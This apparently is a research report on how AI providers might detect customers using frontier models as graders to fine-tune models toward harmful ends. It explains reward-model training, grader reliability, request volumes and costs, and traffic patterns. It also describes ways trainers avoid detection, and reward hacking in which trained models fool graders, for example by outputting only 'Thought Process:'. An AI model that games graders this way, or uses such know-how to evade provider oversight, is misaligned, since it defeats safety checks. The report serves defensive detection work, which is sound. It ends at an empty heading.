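# Detecting the use of frontier models as graders for harmful fine-tuning

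## What it means to use a frontier model as a grader in harmful training

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The companies behind these models, called providers, run them on computers they control and sell access to them. Most business customers connect through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive the model's replies. Customers use the models to write code, answer support mail, summarise documents and judge text written by another model. A model used as a judge is called a grader, or LLM (large language model) judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security literature on such judges, lists benchmarking, automated evaluation and reinforcement learning among the areas where the practice has spread.

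In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdicts shape another model, usually for a harmless purpose. But someone could pay a provider for verdicts that train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests or to become skilled at a dangerous task. Training with either aim is harmful fine-tuning. No case of a frontier model grading for such training is publicly known. The cases that providers have published concern companies copying capabilities for commercial use, so most of the evidence comes from that related problem.

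### Fine-tuning and the training loop

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to produce any given text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning trains it further, on far less material and for a narrower purpose. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with good answers, and a program adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has put the weights online for download.

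Reinforcement learning does without the good answers. The trainer needs only questions and some way of scoring what the model writes, and then runs a loop:

1. The trained model writes several answers to one question.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The training program changes the weights slightly, so that the better-scored answers become more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely.
4. The slightly changed model goes on to the next question.

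Suppose the trained model writes four answers and the grader scores them 2, 5, 7 and 6. The mean is 5. Subtracting it from each score gives −3, 0, +2 and +1, and these differences (researchers call them advantages) tell the training program what to do. It raises the probability of the answers that scored 7 and 6, lowers that of the answer that scored 2, and leaves the one that scored exactly 5 alone. In symbols, if $r_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$ to question $x$, the advantage is $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, and the program moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

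$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Some versions add a scaling step. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 1.87, which turns the advantages into −1.60, 0, +1.07 and +0.53.

A strict grader works as well as a generous one. Scores of 0, 3, 5 and 4, for example, have a mean of 3 and produce the same advantages. But if a grader gives every answer the same score, the model learns nothing. The trainer therefore needs a grader that can tell a better answer from a worse one.

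A reward model is anything that gives an answer the score that training tries to raise. A frontier model can score answers directly, or the trainer can use its judgments to train a smaller reward model and run that locally. Either way, the same program that makes a model more polite will make it less cautious if less cautious answers score higher.

### How AI feedback replaced human ratings

The scores used to come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI made well known in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, paid labellers ranked a model's answers. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the original model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. RLHF works, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and raters have to read a lot of unpleasant text.

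In December 2022 Anthropic researchers published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model did part of the rating. They wrote a list of principles, showed a language model pairs of answers, and asked which answer better fitted a given principle. The model's choices replaced human labels on harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons on helpfulness. The researchers called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In 2023 Google researchers compared RLAIF with reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that people rated the resulting models about equally on summarising and helpful dialogue. The Google researchers also tried a variant with no separate reward model, in which a language model scored each answer during training.

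Constitutional AI was a safety method with principles chosen for that purpose, but its mechanism isn't specific to safety. It needs written criteria, which whoever runs the training writes, and a model competent enough to apply them.

### Pairwise comparison and rubric grading

Grading requests come in two main formats.

A pairwise comparison shows the grader two answers to a question and asks which is better. For example, the question might be why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A is that the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow ones, and answer B is that frost paints the leaves. The grader replies "A". A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, can turn many such verdicts into scores. It takes the probability that A beats B to be $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two answers' scores, so an answer whose score is one point higher should win about 73%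 of the time. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in this way.

In rubric grading, the grader scores a text against a written list of criteria. A request might contain a bread recipe and instructions to give four points if every ingredient has a quantity, three if the steps are in a workable order, and three if the recipe gives an oven temperature. A recipe that lacks only the temperature gets 7 out of 10, and the training loop can use that score directly.

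Al Masoud and colleagues express both formats in one formula, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$. Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ samples to judge, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), $P_\theta$ is the judging model with fixed weights $\theta$, and $R$ is the verdict. When $n = 1$, the model assesses the sample in absolute terms. When $n = 2$, it compares the two samples, and when $n$ is larger, it ranks them. The verdict can be a number, a label, a preference or a written rationale.

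In the formula, the provider receives $X_n$ and $C$ and returns $R$. The verdict may be a single digit or letter, with nothing hazardous in it. If a grading exchange contains anything dangerous, it will mostly be in what the customer sent, whereas when someone requests a dangerous recipe, the dangerous content is in the reply. A written rationale can put some of it in the grader's reply too, since it can explain to the customer what a bad answer got wrong.

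### Grading, imitation and fine-tuning services

A provider worried about its model helping to train other models faces at least three separate problems that differ mainly in how much the provider can see.

The best-documented way to use a frontier model to train another model is imitation, in which the customer collects the frontier model's answers and trains the other model to produce similar ones. Imitation is a form of distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes as a second model learning to replicate an originator model's capabilities by training on its outputs. Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil commercial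 models for research. In imitation, the other model trains on the text the provider sends out, so the provider holds a copy of the training material.

Misuse of a fine-tuning service is different because the evidence is on the company's servers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own machines. The customer uploads the training data or runs the training through the company's interface, and the company can inspect the material and test the resulting model, though it may choose not to. Thinking Machines, which lets customers modify open-weight models on its service, reserves the right in its *Service Terms of Use* to monitor customer content by automated or manual review, but accepts no obligation to do so.

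The provider sees much less when its model is used only for grading. In the worked example above, it would receive the question, the four answers and any criteria the customer wrote, and would have a record of the scores 2, 5, 7 and 6. The customer subtracts the mean and changes the weights on its own machines. The provider never has the trained model and cannot test it. It also cannot tell directly whether a model is being trained, because a customer who is only checking the quality of a chatbot sends requests of the same form.

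Providers increasingly treat grading as a kind of distillation, although it fits the Forum's description poorly because the trained model learns from its own answers and the frontier model only decides which of them count. A newer post, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), defines adversarial distillation more broadly, as the unauthorised and systematic use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help "train, reproduce, or improve another model". This covers grading, since a score helps to improve a model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explicitly lists another model's "judgments about which answers are better and why" among the things a model can learn from. Toner likewise counts AI-generated rankings and ratings among the training data of frontier developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes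 rubric-based grading, which made Claude serve as a reward model, among the uses it attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Treating grading as a form of distillation is useful because the teams and tools that look for distillation will also look at grading traffic. But it can give a misleading picture of how well defences work against grading. Much of OpenAI's recent effort has gone into protecting its models' reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model generates before its final answer and that OpenAI withholds from customers. OpenAI reports that in an internal test, attacks that tried to recover this reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first protected, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger defences. This is a large improvement in protection against imitation, but it does little to stop a customer who wants a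 score, because the score is the visible answer.

### What the terms of use forbid

Providers' contracts contain two relevant kinds of ban, one on training competing models and one on harmful use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have both.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", and separately require them to follow the company's Usage Policy. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* goes further than the contract, barring customers from using the services to train or develop any AI model without written permission. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, and from using the services or their output in ways that break the law or OpenAI's policies. Google's *Gemini API Additional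 Terms of Service* prohibit developing models that compete with its services, and a preview version of the terms also requires customers to follow Google's Prohibited Use Policy.

According to Toner, the three companies judged that the distillation attempts they found breached the ban on competing models, because the aim was to train direct competitors. The ban fits harmful fine-tuning badly, since someone who strips the refusals from a small open-weight model for private use is hardly competing with OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement also exempts from the ban models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them, and a customer might argue that this covers a reward model kept in-house. That argument would help the customer little, because the exemption applies only to the ban and the customer must still follow OpenAI's policies.

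So the ban on harmful use has to be the main restriction on this kind of grading, and whether it applies depends on the customer's purpose. OpenAI's clause covers what the customer does with output as well as the request itself, so a customer can breach it solely through how they use a score after it leaves OpenAI's servers. Anthropic's Usage Policy also depends on purpose. It prohibits creating malware and building automated tools to compromise many systems without authorisation, but it exempts security research and tool development that the system's owner has authorised. Two customers could therefore send the same request to score a piece of attack code, and only one of them might be in breach of the policy.

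The contracts give a provider some means of finding out. Anthropic's commercial terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service, and they let the company suspend access once it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the rules. A reasonable belief doesn't require proof, but it needs some evidence. In the case of grading, the provider starts with the questions, candidate answers, criteria and its model's scores, along with what it knows about the account. How much can it infer from these about whether a training run exists and what the run is for?

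## Which harmful training runs would need a frontier grader

Detection is useful only when a harmful training run depends on the provider's model. If the trainer can get an equally good reward signal elsewhere, the harmful model will still exist even if the provider catches every suspicious customer. A frontier grader is one of five common ways to steer a model's training, and providers can see little of most of the others.

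| What steers the training | Harmful aims it could serve | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier grader behind an API | Open-ended skills, if the model agrees to grade them; removing refusals | The provider, at every request |
| Open-weight grader | The same aims, with somewhat less reliable verdicts | Nobody, or a hosting company if the trainer rents access |
| Local reward model | Aims close to the judgments it learned from | The provider of the original grader, while the trainer collects judgments |
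| Checking program | Skills with a testable result, such as many hacking tasks | Nobody |
| Imitation of examples, with no reward | Removing refusals; copying skills that the examples contain | The provider, if its model wrote the examples |

### Training without a frontier grader

For tasks with a testable result, a program is usually a better grader than a frontier model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Their cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model typically has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. A program can check the string without anyone judging how the model found it, so training and grading can both run on the trainer's own machines.

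Programs grade less accurately when the form of a correct answer is less fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, and the checkers wrongly reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms, they wrongly reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Plans and advice often have no answer key for a program to check against.

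Imitation needs no reward. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the imitating model may lack the original's safety measures, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the original. A provider sees this only if its own model writes the examples, and the developer may do just as well with another model. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. But imitation has limits. When Wallace and colleagues briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for hacking skill, it had very little effect.

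A local reward model falls somewhere in between, because the trainer may use a provider only once. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, built two such models to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. They trained the models on nearly 100,000 judgments, labelled without new human annotation, and report that the models match commercial judges at 30 to 60 times lower cost. But a fixed reward model tends to grade less accurately as the trained model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. The trainer would then probably need new judgments, which could mean returning to the provider.

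The closest substitute is an open-weight grader, which does the same job but can run wherever the trainer chooses. Safety researchers already use such graders. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour that emerges during reinforcement learning, used an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to supply the rewards. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most individuals own, so some trainers would rent access from a hosting company. As the provider, that company could look for the same signs that OpenAI or Anthropic could.

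### How far open-weight graders trail frontier ones

Older benchmarks are little help here. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the top models on RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, had passed 95%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. On the much harder *JudgeBench* (2024), which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the best reward model preferred the right answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

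*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder to score well by guessing, because most of the test requires graders to pick the one correct answer out of four. A small downloadable reward model from the company Skywork, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 out of 100, compared with 79.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On the safety questions, which test whether a grader correctly judges when a model should refuse, the Skywork model scored 96.7, Gemini 88.1 and Claude 89.5. Gemini did much better than the Skywork model in mathematics, scoring 89.8 to its 77.6.

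A high score on this benchmark doesn't guarantee a good training run. Malik and colleagues also found that training can go much worse when the reward model and the trained model come from different families. That favours a reward model that the trainer builds locally from the trained model's family, although the finding may not apply to a frontier model that a customer only prompts.

The models in that comparison are more than a year old. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 2,458 cases. In each case, the grader judged whether a piece of work met one written criterion, and human annotators had already decided the correct answer. The work was either a research report or the record of a coding agent's session. The reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and the session records about 49,400.

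On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 94.7, followed by Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 92.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.6. On coding sessions, which were longer, GPT-5.4 led with 89.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3. The gap between the best frontier grader and the best open-weight one was therefore 2.5 points on reports and 5.1 on coding sessions. Small open-weight models fell much further behind on coding sessions. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 88.1 on reports but 71.6 on coding sessions.

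Frontier graders have trouble with hard material too. No judge reached 70% on a set of agent runs that Sun and colleagues collected, on which human annotators had mostly disagreed at first. Frontier models may also have no useful lead in judging safety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared frontier and open-weight judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences between safer and less safe answers, and found that the frontier models' accuracy advantage largely disappeared.

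These differences are about what one would expect from the models' general abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap on Epoch AI's index of general capability was 8 points, which the organisation compares to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

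Open-weight models may lag the frontier by more than four months. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting of the open-weight models may have inflated the gap on the private benchmarks, though. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be seven or eight months.

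A lag of months limits how long detection can keep a capable grader from a harmful trainer. Even if providers stopped every harmful trainer from using the frontier graders of October 2026, a trainer willing to wait until mid-2027 could download one roughly as good, if the lag holds. A trainer who needs only a grader as good as those at the frontier in early 2026 may not have to wait at all.

### When a weaker grader spoils the training

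Substitutes this close may weaken the case for detection. That case is strongest for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer and the trained model improves only as far as the grader can recognise a better one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the judge's reliability a "first-order concern" in such training. If so, a few points of grader accuracy could determine whether a run works.

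Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of bad answers that a grader wrongly accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi explain that if the errors are random, they shrink the training signal by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$ and one that guesses at random has $J = 0$. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's success rates on criteria that the work meets and on criteria that it doesn't. If $B$ is that score as a fraction, then $J = 2B - 1$. For coding sessions, $J$ is 0.79 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 for Kimi K2.6, so a model would learn about 87% as fast from Kimi and need roughly 15% more training steps. With Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.43, it would need nearly twice as many steps as with GPT-5.4, which would inconvenience the trainer but hardly prevent the training.

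Experiments mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

Errors that the trained model can learn to exploit are much worse. In one experiment, the checker gave credit to wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another, the grader tended to approve anything that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

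Frontier models seem harder to fool in this way. According to the survey, single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled two open-weight models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, an average of 80.6% and 66.8% of the time. The averages were 14.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. This is the best evidence in these studies for a frontier advantage, but all four models are now old and, according to the survey, larger judges aren't reliably safer.

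*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the grader matters by training a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions and changing only the grader between runs. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

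With the weak grader, the trained model learned to get undeserved credit. At the first check in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

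So judgment quality was the bottleneck. But the strong grader was gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and the weak one was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sells through its API. A trainer could therefore have gotten good judgments without any provider knowing. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train against a frontier model, so their results don't rule out that one would have done better still. But GPT-5 agreed with the panel only 0.5 points more often than gpt-oss-120b on medicine and 0.9 points more often on science, which suggests the difference would be small at most.

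In the same study, judges who applied the written criteria preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges who saw no criteria preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, because the criteria mostly rewarded mentioning things. Someone who doesn't know a field well enough to write good criteria will therefore get a poor model even with an excellent grader.

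The reply to the substitutes argument therefore applies to only some open-ended runs. A frontier grader should matter most when the work being graded is long, when judging it takes specialist knowledge, and when the trained model is close to the open-weight frontier. Qwen2.5-7B was far weaker than either of its graders. A trainer who starts from the best open-weight model can't download a generally more capable grader and can reach stronger ones only through APIs.

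### Three illustrative trainers

How much a frontier grader adds also depends on who is training the model. Three hypothetical trainers cover most of the range: an individual who wants a model that never refuses, a small group that wants a model skilled in a specialised hazardous field, and a laboratory that trains models at scale.

**The individual** gains almost nothing from a frontier grader. Reinforcement learning with a grader can weaken a model's refusals, but a weaker grader is enough, because telling a refusal from an answer takes little expertise. Often the individual doesn't need to train anything, because "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, as Wallace and colleagues note.

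Some people might use a frontier grader anyway, because an API is convenient and cheap. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which used a grader to make small models safer, the grader's verdicts cost between $1.60 and $2.20 per training run. A provider could catch such a person and close their account, but that would do little to stop them from training the harmful model.

**The small group** has the most to gain from a frontier grader, though how much depends heavily on its field. If it is training a model to hack, programs can check much of the work, so open-weight models' longer lag in cyber capabilities matters less. In biology, a program can check multiple-choice answers but not whether a laboratory procedure would work. The group's members may not be able to judge that either, so a grader with more expertise than theirs would be worth paying for.

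Wallace and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how hard this is. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which is more than many small groups have. Their fine-tuned model did well on written biology questions but fell far short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats.

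That result is from August 2025, and a group starting now would have better starting models. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and Kimi K2.6 about 152. The benefit of a frontier grader is harder to estimate, because none of the benchmarks above tests graders on hazardous specialist material. The frontier model might refuse to grade such material, or might lack the knowledge to grade it correctly. Still, this is the case where losing access to a frontier grader is most likely to leave the trainer without a good replacement.

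**The laboratory** has its own hardware and staff, and probably its own models. The closest real cases are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. Toner cites Anthropic's count of over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts. The companies' aims were commercial, but these cases show how many outputs a determined laboratory can get from a frontier model.

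Cost would not stop such a laboratory. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, lists April 2026 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $0.60 for Kimi K2.5. At those rates, grading a million coding sessions as long as those in Peng and colleagues' benchmark would cost about $124,000 with GPT-5.4 and $30,000 with Kimi. Sun and colleagues call the most reliable judges far too expensive for millions of judgments, which is true on an academic budget but not for a company that trains large models.

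A laboratory with capable models of its own could manage without frontier graders. Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.6, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90.8 on research reports and 83.8 on coding sessions in the same benchmark. Even so, Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric grading, most likely because it wanted somewhat better judgments than its own models could give. If a provider cut off such a laboratory, it would lose that advantage until its own graders caught up, which current estimates suggest would take months.

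## What grading traffic looks like and how much a training run produces

Several research groups have described how they use paid graders to train models for ordinary purposes, and some have published the exact wording of their requests. A harmful run would use the same loop, so its traffic should have much the same form, with different questions and criteria.

### Requests and replies

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and science questions, and changed the grader between runs. Every scoring request used the same template, which began with instructions to rate an answer on a fixed scale, followed by the question, the answer and a list of criteria, each between fixed tags. The grader had to reply in JSON with a single number, such as {"rating": 4}, and no explanation.

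The replies are shorter still in *Grad2Reward* (2026), which sends a separate request for each criterion and has the grader answer True or False. But *RubricEM* (2026) trained an agent to search the web and write research reports, and its grader, Gemini 3 Flash, added a brief justification to every score. Short replies are therefore common in grading for training, but not universal.

There is also good evidence that the provider sees several answers to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which all these runs used in some form, trains a model by comparing several of its answers to each question. Liu and colleagues, *RubricEM* and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) all generated eight answers per question. When the grader scores each answer separately, the provider receives eight requests that are identical except for the answer.

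A model learns nothing from equal scores, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* counts how many pairs of answers are tied. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied.

*RubricEM* addressed this problem by changing the criteria during training. For each question, the grader read all eight attempts and proposed criteria that separated the better ones from the worse ones. When the list got too long, a program deleted the criteria on which the scores varied least. Someone who only wants to measure quality has no reason to delete such criteria, because it is useful to know that every answer meets a criterion. Criteria that keep changing are probably a fairly specific sign of training, but Liu and colleagues kept theirs fixed, so a provider can't count on seeing such changes.

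Some trainers also request the probabilities behind a rating. If the grader puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the trainer can record 4.4 instead of 4. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, but couldn't do it with Gemini because Google's API didn't offer the option. An evaluator might want the extra precision too, so requesting probabilities is weak evidence of training.

### Bursts and changing answers

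Scoring is only one stage of the training loop, so grading requests should arrive in bursts, as they did in the *RubricEM* run. At each step, the researchers' program sent 32 requests for new criteria at once, then 256 scoring requests at once, and the grading took about five minutes. The run reached step 1,432 in 20 days, an average of one step every 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues' runs were much faster. They sent 64 answers for scoring at each of 100 steps and finished in about an hour, or roughly 36 seconds per step.

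Grading requests may arrive less regularly than this suggests. Waiting for a grader leaves expensive hardware idle, so trainers try to overlap grading with other work. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trained agents to use a computer, began judging while the agent was still working. This cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round and also spread out the requests. *RubricEM* also reported delays from API limits and hardware failures, and halved the number of machines after a week because the APIs couldn't keep up. Published runs therefore support expecting bursts of requests, but the idea that the bursts come at regular intervals is mostly an inference from how the training loop works.

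The candidate answers should also change during the run, since each burst comes from a slightly different model. Liu and colleagues measured the length of their model's answers to a set of medical questions. The answers averaged 1,610 characters before training, 3,869 after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and 4,260 after training with DeepSeek-V3.1. During training, the answers first got slightly shorter and then grew steadily.

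A provider can easily measure answer length, but it doesn't always change during training. When Liu and colleagues penalised long answers, the average after training was only 1,815 characters, or 1,629 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

A rising average score should be a more general sign, because training aims to raise it. The provider has every score, and the average would normally rise even in a failed run where the model learned to fool the grader. It is harder to establish that one model wrote all the answers, because the provider would have to infer this from their style, and none of these studies tested whether that works.

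### How many requests a run needs

If a trainer has $P$ questions, generates $G$ answers to each and goes through the questions $E$ times, the number of scores is

$$N_{\text{scores}} = P \times G \times E$$

If the grader instead compares every pair of answers to a question, the number of comparisons is

$$N_{\text{pairs}} = P \times E \times \frac{G(G-1)}{2}$$

With eight answers per question there are 28 pairs, and with 16 there are 120. Three generic cases show what this means in practice.

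- A small run with 1,000 questions, eight answers to each and three passes needs 24,000 scores. Comparing all pairs would take 84,000 requests.
- A large run with 20,000 questions, 16 answers to each and two passes needs 640,000 scores. Comparing all pairs would take 4.8 million requests, so the trainer would probably score the answers one at a time.
- A one-off collection of 30,000 comparisons provides the data for a local reward model. The traffic then stops, although the training has yet to begin.

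Published runs are of similar size. Liu and colleagues needed 6,400 scores for each run. *RubricEM* reports results from step 1,400 of a run that had by then needed 358,400 scores and another 44,800 requests for new criteria, not counting retries. The run had about 4,900 questions, so each came up about nine times on average. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) used two passes, so the two passes in the large run are also realistic.

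A one-off collection can be much smaller than 30,000 comparisons. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built a local grader from 500 answers, which GPT-4o labelled against 3,766 criteria in total at a cost of about $2.43. The local grader then supplied all the training rewards, without GPT-4o. The resulting model scored 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for a model trained with a larger open-weight grader. The paper doesn't compare it with a model trained on GPT-4o's own scores, and it reuses the grader only with the same kind of criteria. Still, a provider would have little chance of noticing anything unusual in only 500 answers.

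The number of requests also depends on how the trainer divides up the grading. In the small run, the grader could rank all eight answers to a question in one request, which would reduce the total to 3,000. If the trainer sent a separate request for each criterion, as in *Grad2Reward*, and used about 7.5 criteria per answer, as in the GPT-4o labelling, the total would be 180,000, or 60 times as many. The grader sees 24,000 answers in each case, so the provider could judge the run's size better by counting distinct answers than by counting requests.

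### What the grading costs

To estimate the cost, suppose that the question and criteria take up 500 tokens, each answer takes up 1,000, and the reply takes up 50. A scoring request then has 1,500 input tokens and a comparison has 2,500. At an assumed frontier price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a score costs

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 4 + 50 \times 20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.007$$

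and a comparison costs $0.011. The table also gives the cost at $0.50 and $3, the prices that *RubricEM* lists for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Case | Requests | Cost at $4 and $20 | Cost at $0.50 and $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run, single scores | 24,000 | $168 | $22 |
| Small run, all pairs | 84,000 | $924 | $118 |
| Large run, single scores | 640,000 | $4,480 | $576 |
| One-off collection of comparisons | 30,000 | $330 | $42 |

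These figures assume the grader replies without reasoning first. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before replying and the provider bills them as output, a score costs $0.027 at the higher price. The small run would then cost $648 and the large one $17,280. Longer answers would also raise the cost, and the *RubricEM* agent could write up to 18,432 tokens per attempt.

Actual bills can be lower. Liu and colleagues paid $18.42 for one run's 6,400 scores from GPT-4o, or about $0.003 each. The same number of scores from GPT-4o-mini cost $0.99. A hobbyist could easily afford the small run, and a provider could infer almost nothing about what a customer was doing from a bill of a few hundred dollars.

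### Legitimate customers with similar traffic

Many companies use graders to check their own products. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, calls this one of the most popular ways to evaluate applications that use language models. Grafana's *Configure online evaluation* explains how to score live traffic continuously, and Kong's *AI LLM as Judge* documents a plugin that sends each question and answer to a grader, which returns a score from 1 to 100. Kong suggests using the scores in feedback systems or "learning pipelines", so a customer could start by monitoring a product and later train on the results without changing the requests.

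Product tests can also include several answers to the same question, because a language model may answer well once and badly the next time. Microsoft's *Grader*, the documentation for a testing tool, gives the number of grading requests as test questions × runs × graders. In its example, five questions with five runs each and one grader produce 25 requests.

Benchmark scoring can be estimated the same way. *SP^2DPO* (2026) calculates the cost of scoring by multiplying the number of questions by the grading requests per question, the cost of each request and an allowance for retries, and warns that scoring can take up most of an experiment's budget. Researchers may well use a grader more for testing a model than for training it. To check their results, Liu and colleagues had a second grader mark the answers of seven trained models to 3,931 medical questions each. That is 27,517 answers, over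 four times as many as one of their training runs needed.

In data filtering, the grader judges material that already exists. Al Masoud and colleagues list labelling, removing noisy examples and verifying annotations among its uses. A company cleaning a million documents might send a million requests from one template and get a one-word reply to each.

Some customers train models with AI feedback and have permission to do so. Liu and colleagues state that they used their graders under the providers' terms of service. Their requests had most of the features of grading for training because they were training a model, but the training was harmless.

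A reliable figure for grading's share of API traffic is hard to find. Anthropic's usage statistics sort requests by task, so grading can be counted under other categories. For example, an early edition of its Economic Index found that API customers used Claude heavily for coding, which could include scoring another model's code. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of business customers' API traffic, compared with 24% of traffic on the consumer service. So legitimate API use is also fairly concentrated.

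*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) gives a better idea of how common the form is. It analyses requests from more than 200 applications at one company, T-Tech. Most requests came from a small set of templates with changing content, and about 63% of the traffic was classification or information extraction, tasks that often have short, structured replies. The model trained in the paper handles 116 million requests a month. It handles as many requests as the small run needs in about nine minutes, and as many as the large run needs in four hours. If a company of this size had a grader check 1% of those requests, it would send 1.16 million grading requests a month, nearly twice as many as the large run.

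### Which features separate training from evaluation

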